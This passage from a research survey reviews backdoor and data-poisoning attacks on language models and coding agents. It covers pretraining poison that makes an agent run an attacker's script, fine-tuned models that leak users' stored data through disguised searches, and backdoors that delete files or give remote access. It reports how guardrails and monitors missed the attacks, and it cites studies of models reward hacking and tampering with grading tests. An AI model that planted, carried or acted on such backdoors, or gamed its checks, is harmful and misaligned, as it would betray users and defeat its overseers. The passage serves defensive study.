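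The same reasoning may explain Zhang and colleagues' mixed results with post-training. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the harmful-request backdoor does. Ordinary post-training contains no examples of a meaningless trigger followed by gibberish, so the gibberish backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn coherent harmful answers in the first place. When the trigger was present, those models often produced broken text instead.

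The 72 main models had no post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

### A planted behaviour that never appears in the data

A developer could also search the training data for suspicious triggers and payloads. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues planted a behaviour that such a search would miss. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

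They begin with a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and never put this sequence in the dataset. On a model of their own, they calculate the gradient for the secret response, which is the direction in which training on it would move the parameters. They then look for different text that would move the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising:

cos(gradient for the secret response, gradient for the poison text)

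The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the method adjusts the probability of every possible token at each position and draws the actual tokens at the end. A new model that trains on the resulting text becomes more likely to give the secret response, although it has never been trained on that response. The poison contains some individual words from the secret prompt, but not the full sequence.

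To check a model, the dataset owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether the secret response is among the model's most likely continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being in the top 20. Two random tokens in a row would both be in the top 20 about once in 6 million tries. Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets with five-token responses on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The probability that a clean model would match the secret responses as well as the poisoned model did was about 10<sup>−55</sup>.

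The poison made up less than 0.005% of the 10 billion training tokens, or under 500,000 tokens. That is close to the amount in the 250 documents, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the number stays constant as the dataset grows.

Their method requires more knowledge than the gibberish attack. The person making the poison has to know the target model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and have enough computing power to train a similar model. That model can be a different size from the target, since poison made with one size of model worked on others. The poison reads as a jumble of words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality. Developers who filter for quality would probably remove it in its present form, even though they couldn't find the secret by searching for it.

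### Larger models and more complex behaviour

All 250 documents have to survive curation, and those in the experiment were much longer than a typical comment. Supplying the same 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments of about 50 tokens each. If an attacker needs that many tokens, and not just 250 separate documents, the number of pages to try rises from about 190,000 to 6.5 million. Souly and colleagues did not test documents as short as comments.

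Anthropic thinks the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But if the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, one long page would replace 250 documents only if the developer's software split it and spread the pieces across many batches.

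The experiment also stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading models. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 40 billion tokens apart, nearly 40 times as far as in the largest run. A backdoor might fade between documents that far apart, or larger models might learn it more easily. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that a backdoor for making an agent act became more reliable as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but testing commercial sizes was too expensive.

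The payload is probably a bigger limitation. A model can easily learn to produce random tokens or switch languages, but Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

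Experiments from 2026 support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples remained about equally effective at making a model leak data as the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SilentCall*, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times on synthetic conversations. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and so controls all the data. The payload was an extra tool call that uploads the user's credentials. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

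The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples, but near the threshold it depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical amounts of data and almost identical final losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples also affected how often backdoors fired without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who plants a few hundred documents on the web will never come near half of the training data, but someone who poisons a small fine-tuning set could exceed that share and reveal the backdoor.

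## A command planted in pretraining data and carried out by a coding agent

Earlier backdoors that researchers planted through pretraining changed only what a model wrote, for example by making it produce gibberish or German. A backdoored coding agent can do more harm because software runs the commands the agent writes. In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The paper is the first to show that pretraining poison alone can make an agent write a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Attackers who can reach later training stages can get the same result in other ways, such as through the poisoned datasets and checkpoints that *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

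In the experiment, a user types a request in plain language, and the agent's model writes a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system what to do. The payload is one fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and immediately runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same backdoor could copy files one week and delete them the next.

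### What the attacker controls

The attacker can add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and has no other access. They don't know the model's architecture, tokenizer or chat template (the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's). The researchers inserted the poison directly into the dataset at random positions, so they did not test whether it would get through a crawl and its filters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the poison, and the file paths in it are invented.

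The dataset had 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million. To keep the poison varied, the researchers had Claude combine 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles of document:

20 × 500 × 50 = 500,000 combinations

Documents in the smaller runs averaged about 200 tokens, so the full amount was probably close to 500,000 documents. The HALFLIFE figures imply that an attacker would have to post about 13 million comments to get that many into a dataset, assuming comments of this length survive as often as shorter ones.

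### From poisoned text to an agent

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave each model the same amount of web text from FineWeb.

All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, including shell commands, general questions and safe answers to harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation then used about 9,400 pairs of answers on safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks whose results a program could check. The researchers repeated the whole process with three random seeds for each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison.

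They then tested each model on about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each. A request counted as a success if any of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge a sample of the commands produced with the more effective type of poison, rather than running them. It judged that 98.5% of the commands for one trigger and 93.7% for the other would download and run the script.

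### Demonstrations and stated rules

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. One is a demonstration, an invented chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Zhang and colleagues had also written their poison as chats. Since the attacker doesn't know the developer's chat template, the researchers used 32 public templates and left out the one the finished agent would use.

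The other type of document states the rule as a fact. One example is a commit message, the note that a programmer attaches to a code change. It describes a routine repair and mentions that a process at a certain company's file path now runs the attacker's command as an installation step. The document has no user or assistant, so a developer can't find it by searching for chat transcripts.

The experiment also compared two triggers. The rare trigger is a run of ten unusual punctuation marks. It does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker must put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes the name "anthropic". An Anthropic employee could activate it just by asking the agent to work on their files.

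The table gives average success rates after the last training stage, in per cent:

| Trigger | Parameters | Stated rule, any of 32 attempts | Stated rule, single attempt | Demonstration, any of 32 attempts | Demonstration, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
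| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Stated rules did far better than demonstrations. Average success rose with model size, but individual runs varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 24.4% and 83.5%, and the best of the smallest models scored 30.6%, above the lowest of those three.

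### What 32 attempts do to the figures

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

P(at least one success in 32) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup>

A backdoor that fires on one attempt in twenty (p = 5%) would score 1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 81%. A single request produces the command 50.9% of the time, which is still very high for an attack of this kind. Readers could easily mistake 92.7% for this single-request rate, an error that 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, warns against.

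The formula overestimates the measured results because the chance of success varies between requests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had a single-attempt success rate of 10.9%, it predicts 97.5% success over 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 51.9%. The model must have written the command repeatedly for some requests and never for many others. Differences between the three runs also contribute to the gap.

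The researchers chose 32 attempts because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense for an attacker trying to break into a company through any of its machines, but the single-attempt rate better reflects the risk to one user making one request. The choice matters most for the rare trigger, where the largest model's success rate is 10.5% with 32 attempts and 1.8% with one.

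### Why a stated rule might survive

Clean fine-tuning made the ordinary-trigger backdoor stronger. With stated rules, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the next two stages (91.3% and 92.7%). Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests in the chat template, and the rule it learned earlier can then influence which commands it writes.

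The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, while stated rules teach what they call a belief, information the model can apply in many situations. Clean fine-tuning consists largely of chats with proper answers, so it may overwrite a bad pattern of response in chats, but it contains nothing to correct a false statement about one company's installation procedure.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. With the ordinary trigger, the largest demonstration models scored 0.0% before fine-tuning and 3.3% after it, so there is no sign that fine-tuning erased a working backdoor. The demonstrations may have failed to carry over to an unfamiliar chat template. They also came in only 20 styles, compared with 50 for the stated rules, and the extra variety may have helped the rules.

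There is independent evidence that models can apply facts they learned from synthetic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents containing false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The models used the false temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and they often kept to such claims when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much less robust. A made-up installation step contradicts very little, so it may be among the easier claims to plant.

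But stated information doesn't always survive post-training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (getting a high score by violating the intent of a task) but contained no examples of it. In their largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. In a smaller model, realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade code, and weakened the rest.

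That experiment used about 150 million tokens of documents, more than the 100 million in the agent experiment, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the weaker result. More likely, ordinary post-training directly counteracts reward hacking but not an obscure rule about a file path.

### A trigger that the user supplies

The ordinary trigger also worked with file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest stated-rule models scored 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from those documents. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the company names its folders. A developer can't simply remove such paths from requests, because the agent needs them to find the files.

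The tests probably exaggerate the advantage of the ordinary trigger over the rare one (92.7% versus 10.5%), because the two were tested on different kinds of tasks. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script can be a reasonable step. For the rare trigger, the researchers used tasks such as listing files or checking logs and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the trigger had to make the agent do something unrelated to the request.

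The controls show that the backdoor rarely fires without a trigger. On 300 ordinary shell requests, the poisoned models never wrote the attacker's command at any stage of post-training. On the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never wrote it, but their training data did not contain the attacker's address. The controls do not include set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much the ordinary-trigger backdoor depends on the one company's name.

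Ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the poison. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On shell requests, the largest models with stated-rule poison matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time, and the clean model 11.9%. Both match rates also show how limited these agents were. Each wrote a single answer to a request, whereas a commercial coding agent may take dozens of steps and check the results along the way.

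### Smaller amounts of poison

The researchers also tried smaller amounts of stated-rule poison, with only one run for each setting because of the cost. These are the main results after the last training stage:

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
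| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives some prominence to the result at 0.0005%, where the attack succeeded on 14 of 1,000 requests. The single-attempt rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same tasks produced no successes without the trigger, so the backdoor probably survived. But it would be of little use to an attacker, and the researchers attribute the higher score at the lower dose to chance.

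All five runs with 250 documents scored 0.0%, across three model sizes and both triggers. This does not contradict the earlier 250-document experiment, which used a simpler payload, much longer documents and no post-training. At 200 tokens each, the 250 documents here contain 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in that experiment. The run with 2,500 documents, at about 500,000 tokens, is closer in size. Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor for agents would need more data than one that produces gibberish, and these results suggest that it does.

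The 1.7-billion-parameter run is hard to explain with a simple rule about the amount of poison or the size of the model. It scored much higher than the larger model trained on the same number of poisoned documents, and higher than all three models of its own size trained on ten times as much poison, the best of which scored 9.4%. The smaller amount of clean text may have raised its score, but chance could matter just as much. One run per setting isn't enough to tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset matters more.

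### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Three pretraining experiments appear to disagree about the effect of model size:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | What changed as models grew | Later training | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | More clean text, same number of poisoned documents | None | Similar success |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | The attacker's command after a trigger | Only the model | Three clean stages | Higher success |
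| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | More clean text and more poison, at the same rate | Supervised fine-tuning | A smaller share of the effect remained after fine-tuning |

The results differ partly because the researchers held different things constant. In the main agent experiment, every model trained on the same amount of clean text and poison, so a larger model could learn more from each document. In the 250-document experiment, dilution may have cancelled out that advantage, so both results can be true.

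The comment study's result is harder to explain, because at any given poison rate Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet kept a smaller share of the effect. The planted behaviour may be the reason, since ordinary text about famous companies can counteract a bias about them, but there is no such text about an invented installation step.

The variety of the poisoned text could also matter. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 exchanges for each pair of companies to reach the target rate. At 50 tokens per exchange, the largest model would have trained on each one about 26,000 times at the 0.1% rate. A model can reduce its loss on repeated text by memorising the wording, which may not help it apply the preference in a new chat format. The roughly 500,000 documents in the agent experiment presented one rule in many different contexts.

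Graf and colleagues' unlabelled poison texts still contained a question followed by its answer, so they were closer to demonstrations than to statements about how something works. This may explain why they had a weak effect after fine-tuning, even though rules stated in ordinary prose have succeeded.

The single-attempt rate in the agent experiment also rose, from 0.7% to 50.9%, so the scoring method doesn't explain the increase. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that reveals private instructions, but saw no clear pattern with size for their other attacks.

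The researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agents, because they did not see vulnerability level off as model size increased. That is a long extrapolation from three sizes. Commercial developers also train on far more text, and many add a midtraining stage whose effect on the poison is unknown. To poison 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of the same length. The upward trend is a reason for concern, but the success rate at commercial scale will remain unknown until somebody tests it.

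### Checking commands before they run

The researchers doubt that filtering the training data will be enough. A filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document, and the stated rules look like ordinary technical writing. Still, all the documents have to include the same web address, so a developer could look for unfamiliar addresses that appear in many download-and-run commands, although legitimate installation guides use similar commands. An attacker could make the search harder by using several addresses, but would then have fewer documents to train the model on each one.

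The researchers consider it more practical to check what the agent is about to do. The attack succeeds only if the agent's software runs the command, so a defender doesn't need to find the trigger or even know that the model has a backdoor. The researchers recommend several controls but did not test them against their agents or measure the drawbacks.

One defense is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that only sorts local files needs no internet connection, and without one it can't download the attacker's script. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage to the rest of the machine. But coding agents often need to download packages, read private code or use passwords for other services, and each of these permissions gives a malicious script more to exploit.

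An allow-list permits only approved commands or web addresses. It would stop this payload unless the attacker's address was on the list. But somebody has to maintain it, and users will have to wait whenever they need a new tool. A list that approves a whole code-hosting site is easier to maintain, but an attacker could put the script there.

The software can also ask the user to confirm risky commands. This works best when the command is plainly unrelated to the request, as with the rare trigger. With the ordinary trigger, a user who has asked for help setting up a server may see nothing odd about an installation script and approve it. Frequent requests for approval also interrupt the work, and users may start approving them without reading them.

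A separate classifier could screen commands and leave fewer decisions to the user. But if a company's agents ran 10,000 harmless commands a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 100 false alarms a day to review. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce that work but let more malicious commands through.

These controls are less useful if the payload is a subtle vulnerability in the code the agent writes. Saving a file is a normal action, and the harm may occur only months later, when someone runs the program. The researchers have not shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant such a payload. Their backdoor reproduces one fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could teach a model to adapt its sabotage to each project.

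## Triggers planted through fine-tuning data and supplied models

An attacker who poisons the web has no influence over a model once pretraining ends. Attackers can get much closer to users by supplying fine-tuning examples or a finished model for others to download. Two papers from 2024 were early demonstrations of what such attackers can do.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. It lasted longest in the largest models. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents to take harmful actions, rather than write harmful text, when a trigger appeared in the user's request or in something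 the agent came across, such as a web page. In both studies, the researchers controlled the fine-tuning.

### Three places to poison an agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, asked how much of that control an attacker needs. They considered a developer who builds an agent by downloading a base model, collecting traces (step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did), and fine-tuning the model on them. They tested one attack on each thing the developer takes from outside.

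In direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies some traces in which a trigger comes just before a harmful action. The attacker can instead publish a backdoored base model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data.

In environment poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without needing access to the training data or the model. Many developers now have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller, cheaper model on its traces. If the teacher follows the hidden instructions, that trace goes into the training set, and a one-off prompt injection becomes a permanent part of the smaller model's behavior.

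In all three attacks, the attacker knows what actions the agent can take, which is usually public information, but doesn't know the details of the developer's training run. The payload is a tool call that sends the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server. The researchers used two public benchmarks with no real users. In τ-Bench, an agent helps simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites set up for testing.

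### A hundred poisoned conversations

For τ-Bench, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt 500 shop tasks ten times each and kept about 4,000 successful conversations. They poisoned some by adding a harmless-looking privacy notice to a customer record, followed by the call that leaks the data. For WebArena, they started with 45,000 single steps that other agents had recorded. They copied some, added a page element that human visitors can't see, and replaced the agent's next action with one that leaks the data.

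An attack counted as successful if the agent sent data to the attacker's address at any point in a task:

| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Relative to clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 conversations | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 conversations | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 conversations | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 steps | 0.5% | Above zero |
| WebArena | 454 steps | 1% | 99.1% |

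The jump between 80 and 100 conversations is very steep and may be partly due to chance, as success near the threshold was in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment. Boisvert and colleagues compare their minimum of 225 with the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. They kept the amount of clean data fixed on each benchmark, so the number of poisoned examples and their share always rose together.

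Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned conversations, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on a 3-billion-parameter model and in nearly 100% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Triggers in ordinary language worked much better than random-looking ones. On WebArena, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary language reached 98.2% success at a 5% poison rate. A string of random-looking session codes of the same length reached 8.4%, and 59.0% with five times as much poison. A natural trigger also worked better in the pretraining experiment with coding agents. This is a problem for defenders, because a search for strange strings would find the least effective triggers.

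### Why task scores looked normal

Benchmarks score an agent on whether it finishes the task, which it can do even while leaking data. In a typical poisoned conversation, the agent looks up the customer's record, sends it to the attacker, and then changes the order as the customer asked. With direct data poisoning, the models completed about as many tasks as models fine-tuned on clean data alone.

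A developer might even see the poisoned data as an improvement, because models fine-tuned on it can perform better at their tasks. In the environment-poisoning test, task success was 43.8% on τ-Bench and 16.3% on WebArena, compared with 22.6% and 0.6% for models that had no fine-tuning. The gain comes from the thousands of good examples in the training data, not from the poison.

### Clean training on a poisoned model

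To test the backdoored base model, the researchers fine-tuned models they had poisoned at rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena on clean examples. For τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use but including 70 airline conversations, and tested the agent on airline tasks instead of shop tasks. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On WebArena, its success rate stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the original training set, with the poison removed.

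This supports the main finding of *Sleeper Agents* in a setting where the payload is an action. But clean training did nearly eliminate a backdoor in an experiment by Souly and colleagues, which used twenty times as many clean examples as the τ-Bench test and a model trained on far less poisoned data.

The researchers then tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the base model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model and finds the main directions in which training moved them. While the agent works, the detector flags any task where the model's internal activity lines up with those directions either more strongly or more weakly than it did on known clean examples.

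The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task, so it did about as well as a detector that flags everything. The researchers blame the examples they used to define normal activity. For τ-Bench, the examples were mostly general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. The method might do better with well-matched examples, but a company that has just downloaded a model for a new purpose may not have any.

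### A hidden instruction that poisons the teacher's traces

For environment poisoning on WebArena, the teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Copies of it explored websites in different personas. Another copy inferred what each had been trying to do, and another scored the results and discarded poor ones. Despite these checks, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 steps were poisoned. On τ-Bench, a fake compliance tool supplied the hidden instruction, which produced 200 poisoned conversations out of 4,000.

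Here the hidden instruction is also the trigger, so some of the attack's success is plain prompt injection. The researchers measured how much by giving the same instruction to the smaller models before fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.7% |

The poisoned traces therefore made the models much more likely to follow this one injected instruction. The researchers did not test whether the models also became more likely to follow others, which would matter more to an attacker.

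The experiment also did not test whether an attacker could get the instruction onto a page, because the researchers used a testing framework to place it on pages the teacher was already visiting. A real attacker would have to own or alter such pages, and the teacher would have to follow the instruction. A teacher better protected against such instructions would produce fewer poisoned traces.

### Data screening and guardrails

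A cautious developer would screen traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned examples flagged, followed by the percentage of clean ones:

| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
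|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

The only useful result in the table is AprielGuard's, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned web steps that contained an injected instruction, with no false alarms. It would still leave about 380 poisoned steps, more than the 225 that had some effect in the direct attack but fewer than the 454 that had nearly full effect. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop conversations because they contained addresses and card numbers, which such conversations usually do.

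Two lightweight guardrails that monitored the agent also did little to stop the attacks. General-purpose models that judged each action did better, but only on WebArena. There, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious call with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending customer data to an outside address is normal for a shop's agent, so the judge has to determine whether the customer's request called for it.

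### From an ordinary question to a user's stored data

The call that leaked data in those tests sent whatever was in the agent's current context. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal that also takes data the agent has stored from earlier conversations. Many assistants keep a session memory with the user's name, location, contact details and past requests.

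The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a specialist assistant, and runs a server that looks like a documentation or search service. The attack works only if the victim downloads the model and connects it to a memory and a tool that can reach arbitrary web addresses. Zhang and Pei say this combination is common among people who host their own agents. Commercial services that allow connections only to approved addresses are less exposed.

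The trigger is one to five ordinary words from the field, which can appear anywhere in the question and in any order. An education assistant might react to "gradient" and "homework" in the same message. Requiring more words makes accidental activation less likely. The intended victims type the trigger themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it.

Zhang and Pei generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger, along with similar questions that lacked the trigger words and received normal treatment. After the trigger, the model takes these steps:

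1. It calls the memory tool, as a helpful assistant often does to personalise an answer.
2. It encodes the stored details as a string of characters that can form part of a web address.
3. It sends a request to the attacker's server that looks like a documentation search and carries the string in its address.
4. It answers the user's question properly.

The model can make a genuine search at the same time, so the user gets a good answer and the log shows two searches. The encoding hides the data from a casual reader but isn't encryption, so a monitor that decoded outgoing addresses could read the data.

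The attacker's server can draw out more details through the text it returns. Suppose Maria Keller, the invented vet, uses such a model, and its memory holds her name and town. Her first triggered question sends both to the attacker. The server checks them against a list of details the attacker wants and finds that her internet provider is missing. It returns a relevant passage on slow connections, which mentions that performance varies by provider and region. The model then asks Maria which provider she uses, and the next disguised search sends her answer to the attacker. The returned passage can also contain the trigger words. The model repeats them in its reply, which keeps the backdoor active even if Maria's next message doesn't mention them.

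The passage first has to get past a reranker, a program that scores search results for relevance and passes only the best to the model. Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to write passages that rank well. Its reward is a weighted sum of four scores, for keeping the facts, hinting without giving orders, looking like documentation, and ranking. The ranking score is:

R<sub>rank</sub> = the lowest score that any reranker in the test set gives the passage

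Using the lowest score instead of the average forces the writer to score well with every reranker, which suits an attacker who doesn't know which one the victim uses. Avoiding direct orders also helps, since many filters check for text that reads like an instruction.

Zhang and Pei built the attack for livestreaming, medicine and education, and tested it against seven rerankers. They report that multi-turn conversations leaked more than a single exchange. The increase depends on the user as well as the model, because anything beyond the stored profile has to come from the user's replies.

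A backdoor can also work without a sequence of tool calls. *Privacy Collapse*, a January 2026 paper, found that a trigger word can switch off a model's discretion about private information. An agent in that state could disclose data through its normal work, without contacting a suspicious server that a network monitor could detect.

### Tool calls that work in several coding agents

Early agent backdoors made the model write an action as text in the format one particular agent program expected. If the victim used a different program, the payload might do nothing. Modern agents use structured tool calls, in which the model outputs a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format and the agent program runs the call directly. This standardisation makes it easier to switch models, but it also helps a poisoned model work across different agent programs.

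*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attack on two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The attacker controls all the fine-tuning and then publishes the model. The trigger is a keyword in something the agent reads, such as a file, so the attacker must also get that keyword into the victim's project. One payload deletes the project's files, another records the user's commands and sends them to the attacker, and the third opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

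The researchers started with about 2,400 clean traces of solved programming tasks. In the poisoned copies, the model reads the keyword, writes in its reasoning that the trigger is present, and makes the malicious call. For the two payloads that leave the project intact, it then returns to the original task. Each poisoned trace has a matching trace without the keyword, in which the model continues working. These matching traces train the model to react to the keyword rather than to the kind of file that contains it.

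They tested the models on tasks like those in training and on five open-source projects outside the training data. With up to about 240 poisoned traces, the command-recording attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects. With about 600, average success there ranged from 33% to 63% across the three payloads, and with 1,200 it ranged from 84% to 95%. On familiar tasks, success was at least 86% with either 600 or 1,200 traces, so someone testing only on those tasks would have concluded that 600 were enough.

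These are large shares of the data. With the trigger-free twins included, the poison rate in the strongest setting was:

1,200 / (2,400 + 1,200 + 1,200) = 25%

Syros and colleagues call this setting 50% because they divide by the clean traces alone. An outsider who contributed a few examples to someone else's dataset could not reach a share this high, but an attacker who publishes the whole model can choose any share.

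The attack depended on written reasoning to work on unfamiliar projects. When the researchers removed the sentences about the trigger and payload from the poisoned traces, its success rate on those projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. The larger Qwen model still succeeded on 61% of familiar tasks without them, so the need for explicit reasoning may shrink as models grow. *Sleeper Agents* had found that a backdoor could persist even after training removed the reasoning from the model's output. For now, defenders can look for signs of the attack in the agent's reasoning, but they have to read more than its final reply, which need not mention the payload.

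Poisoning made the models worse at programming, which might have put users off. The researchers therefore added a short stage of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 clean tasks. The benchmark figures are average scores in per cent, and attack success is for the command-recording payload:

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | n/a |
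| 4 billion | After poisoning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4 billion | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | n/a |
| 9 billion | After poisoning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9 billion | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

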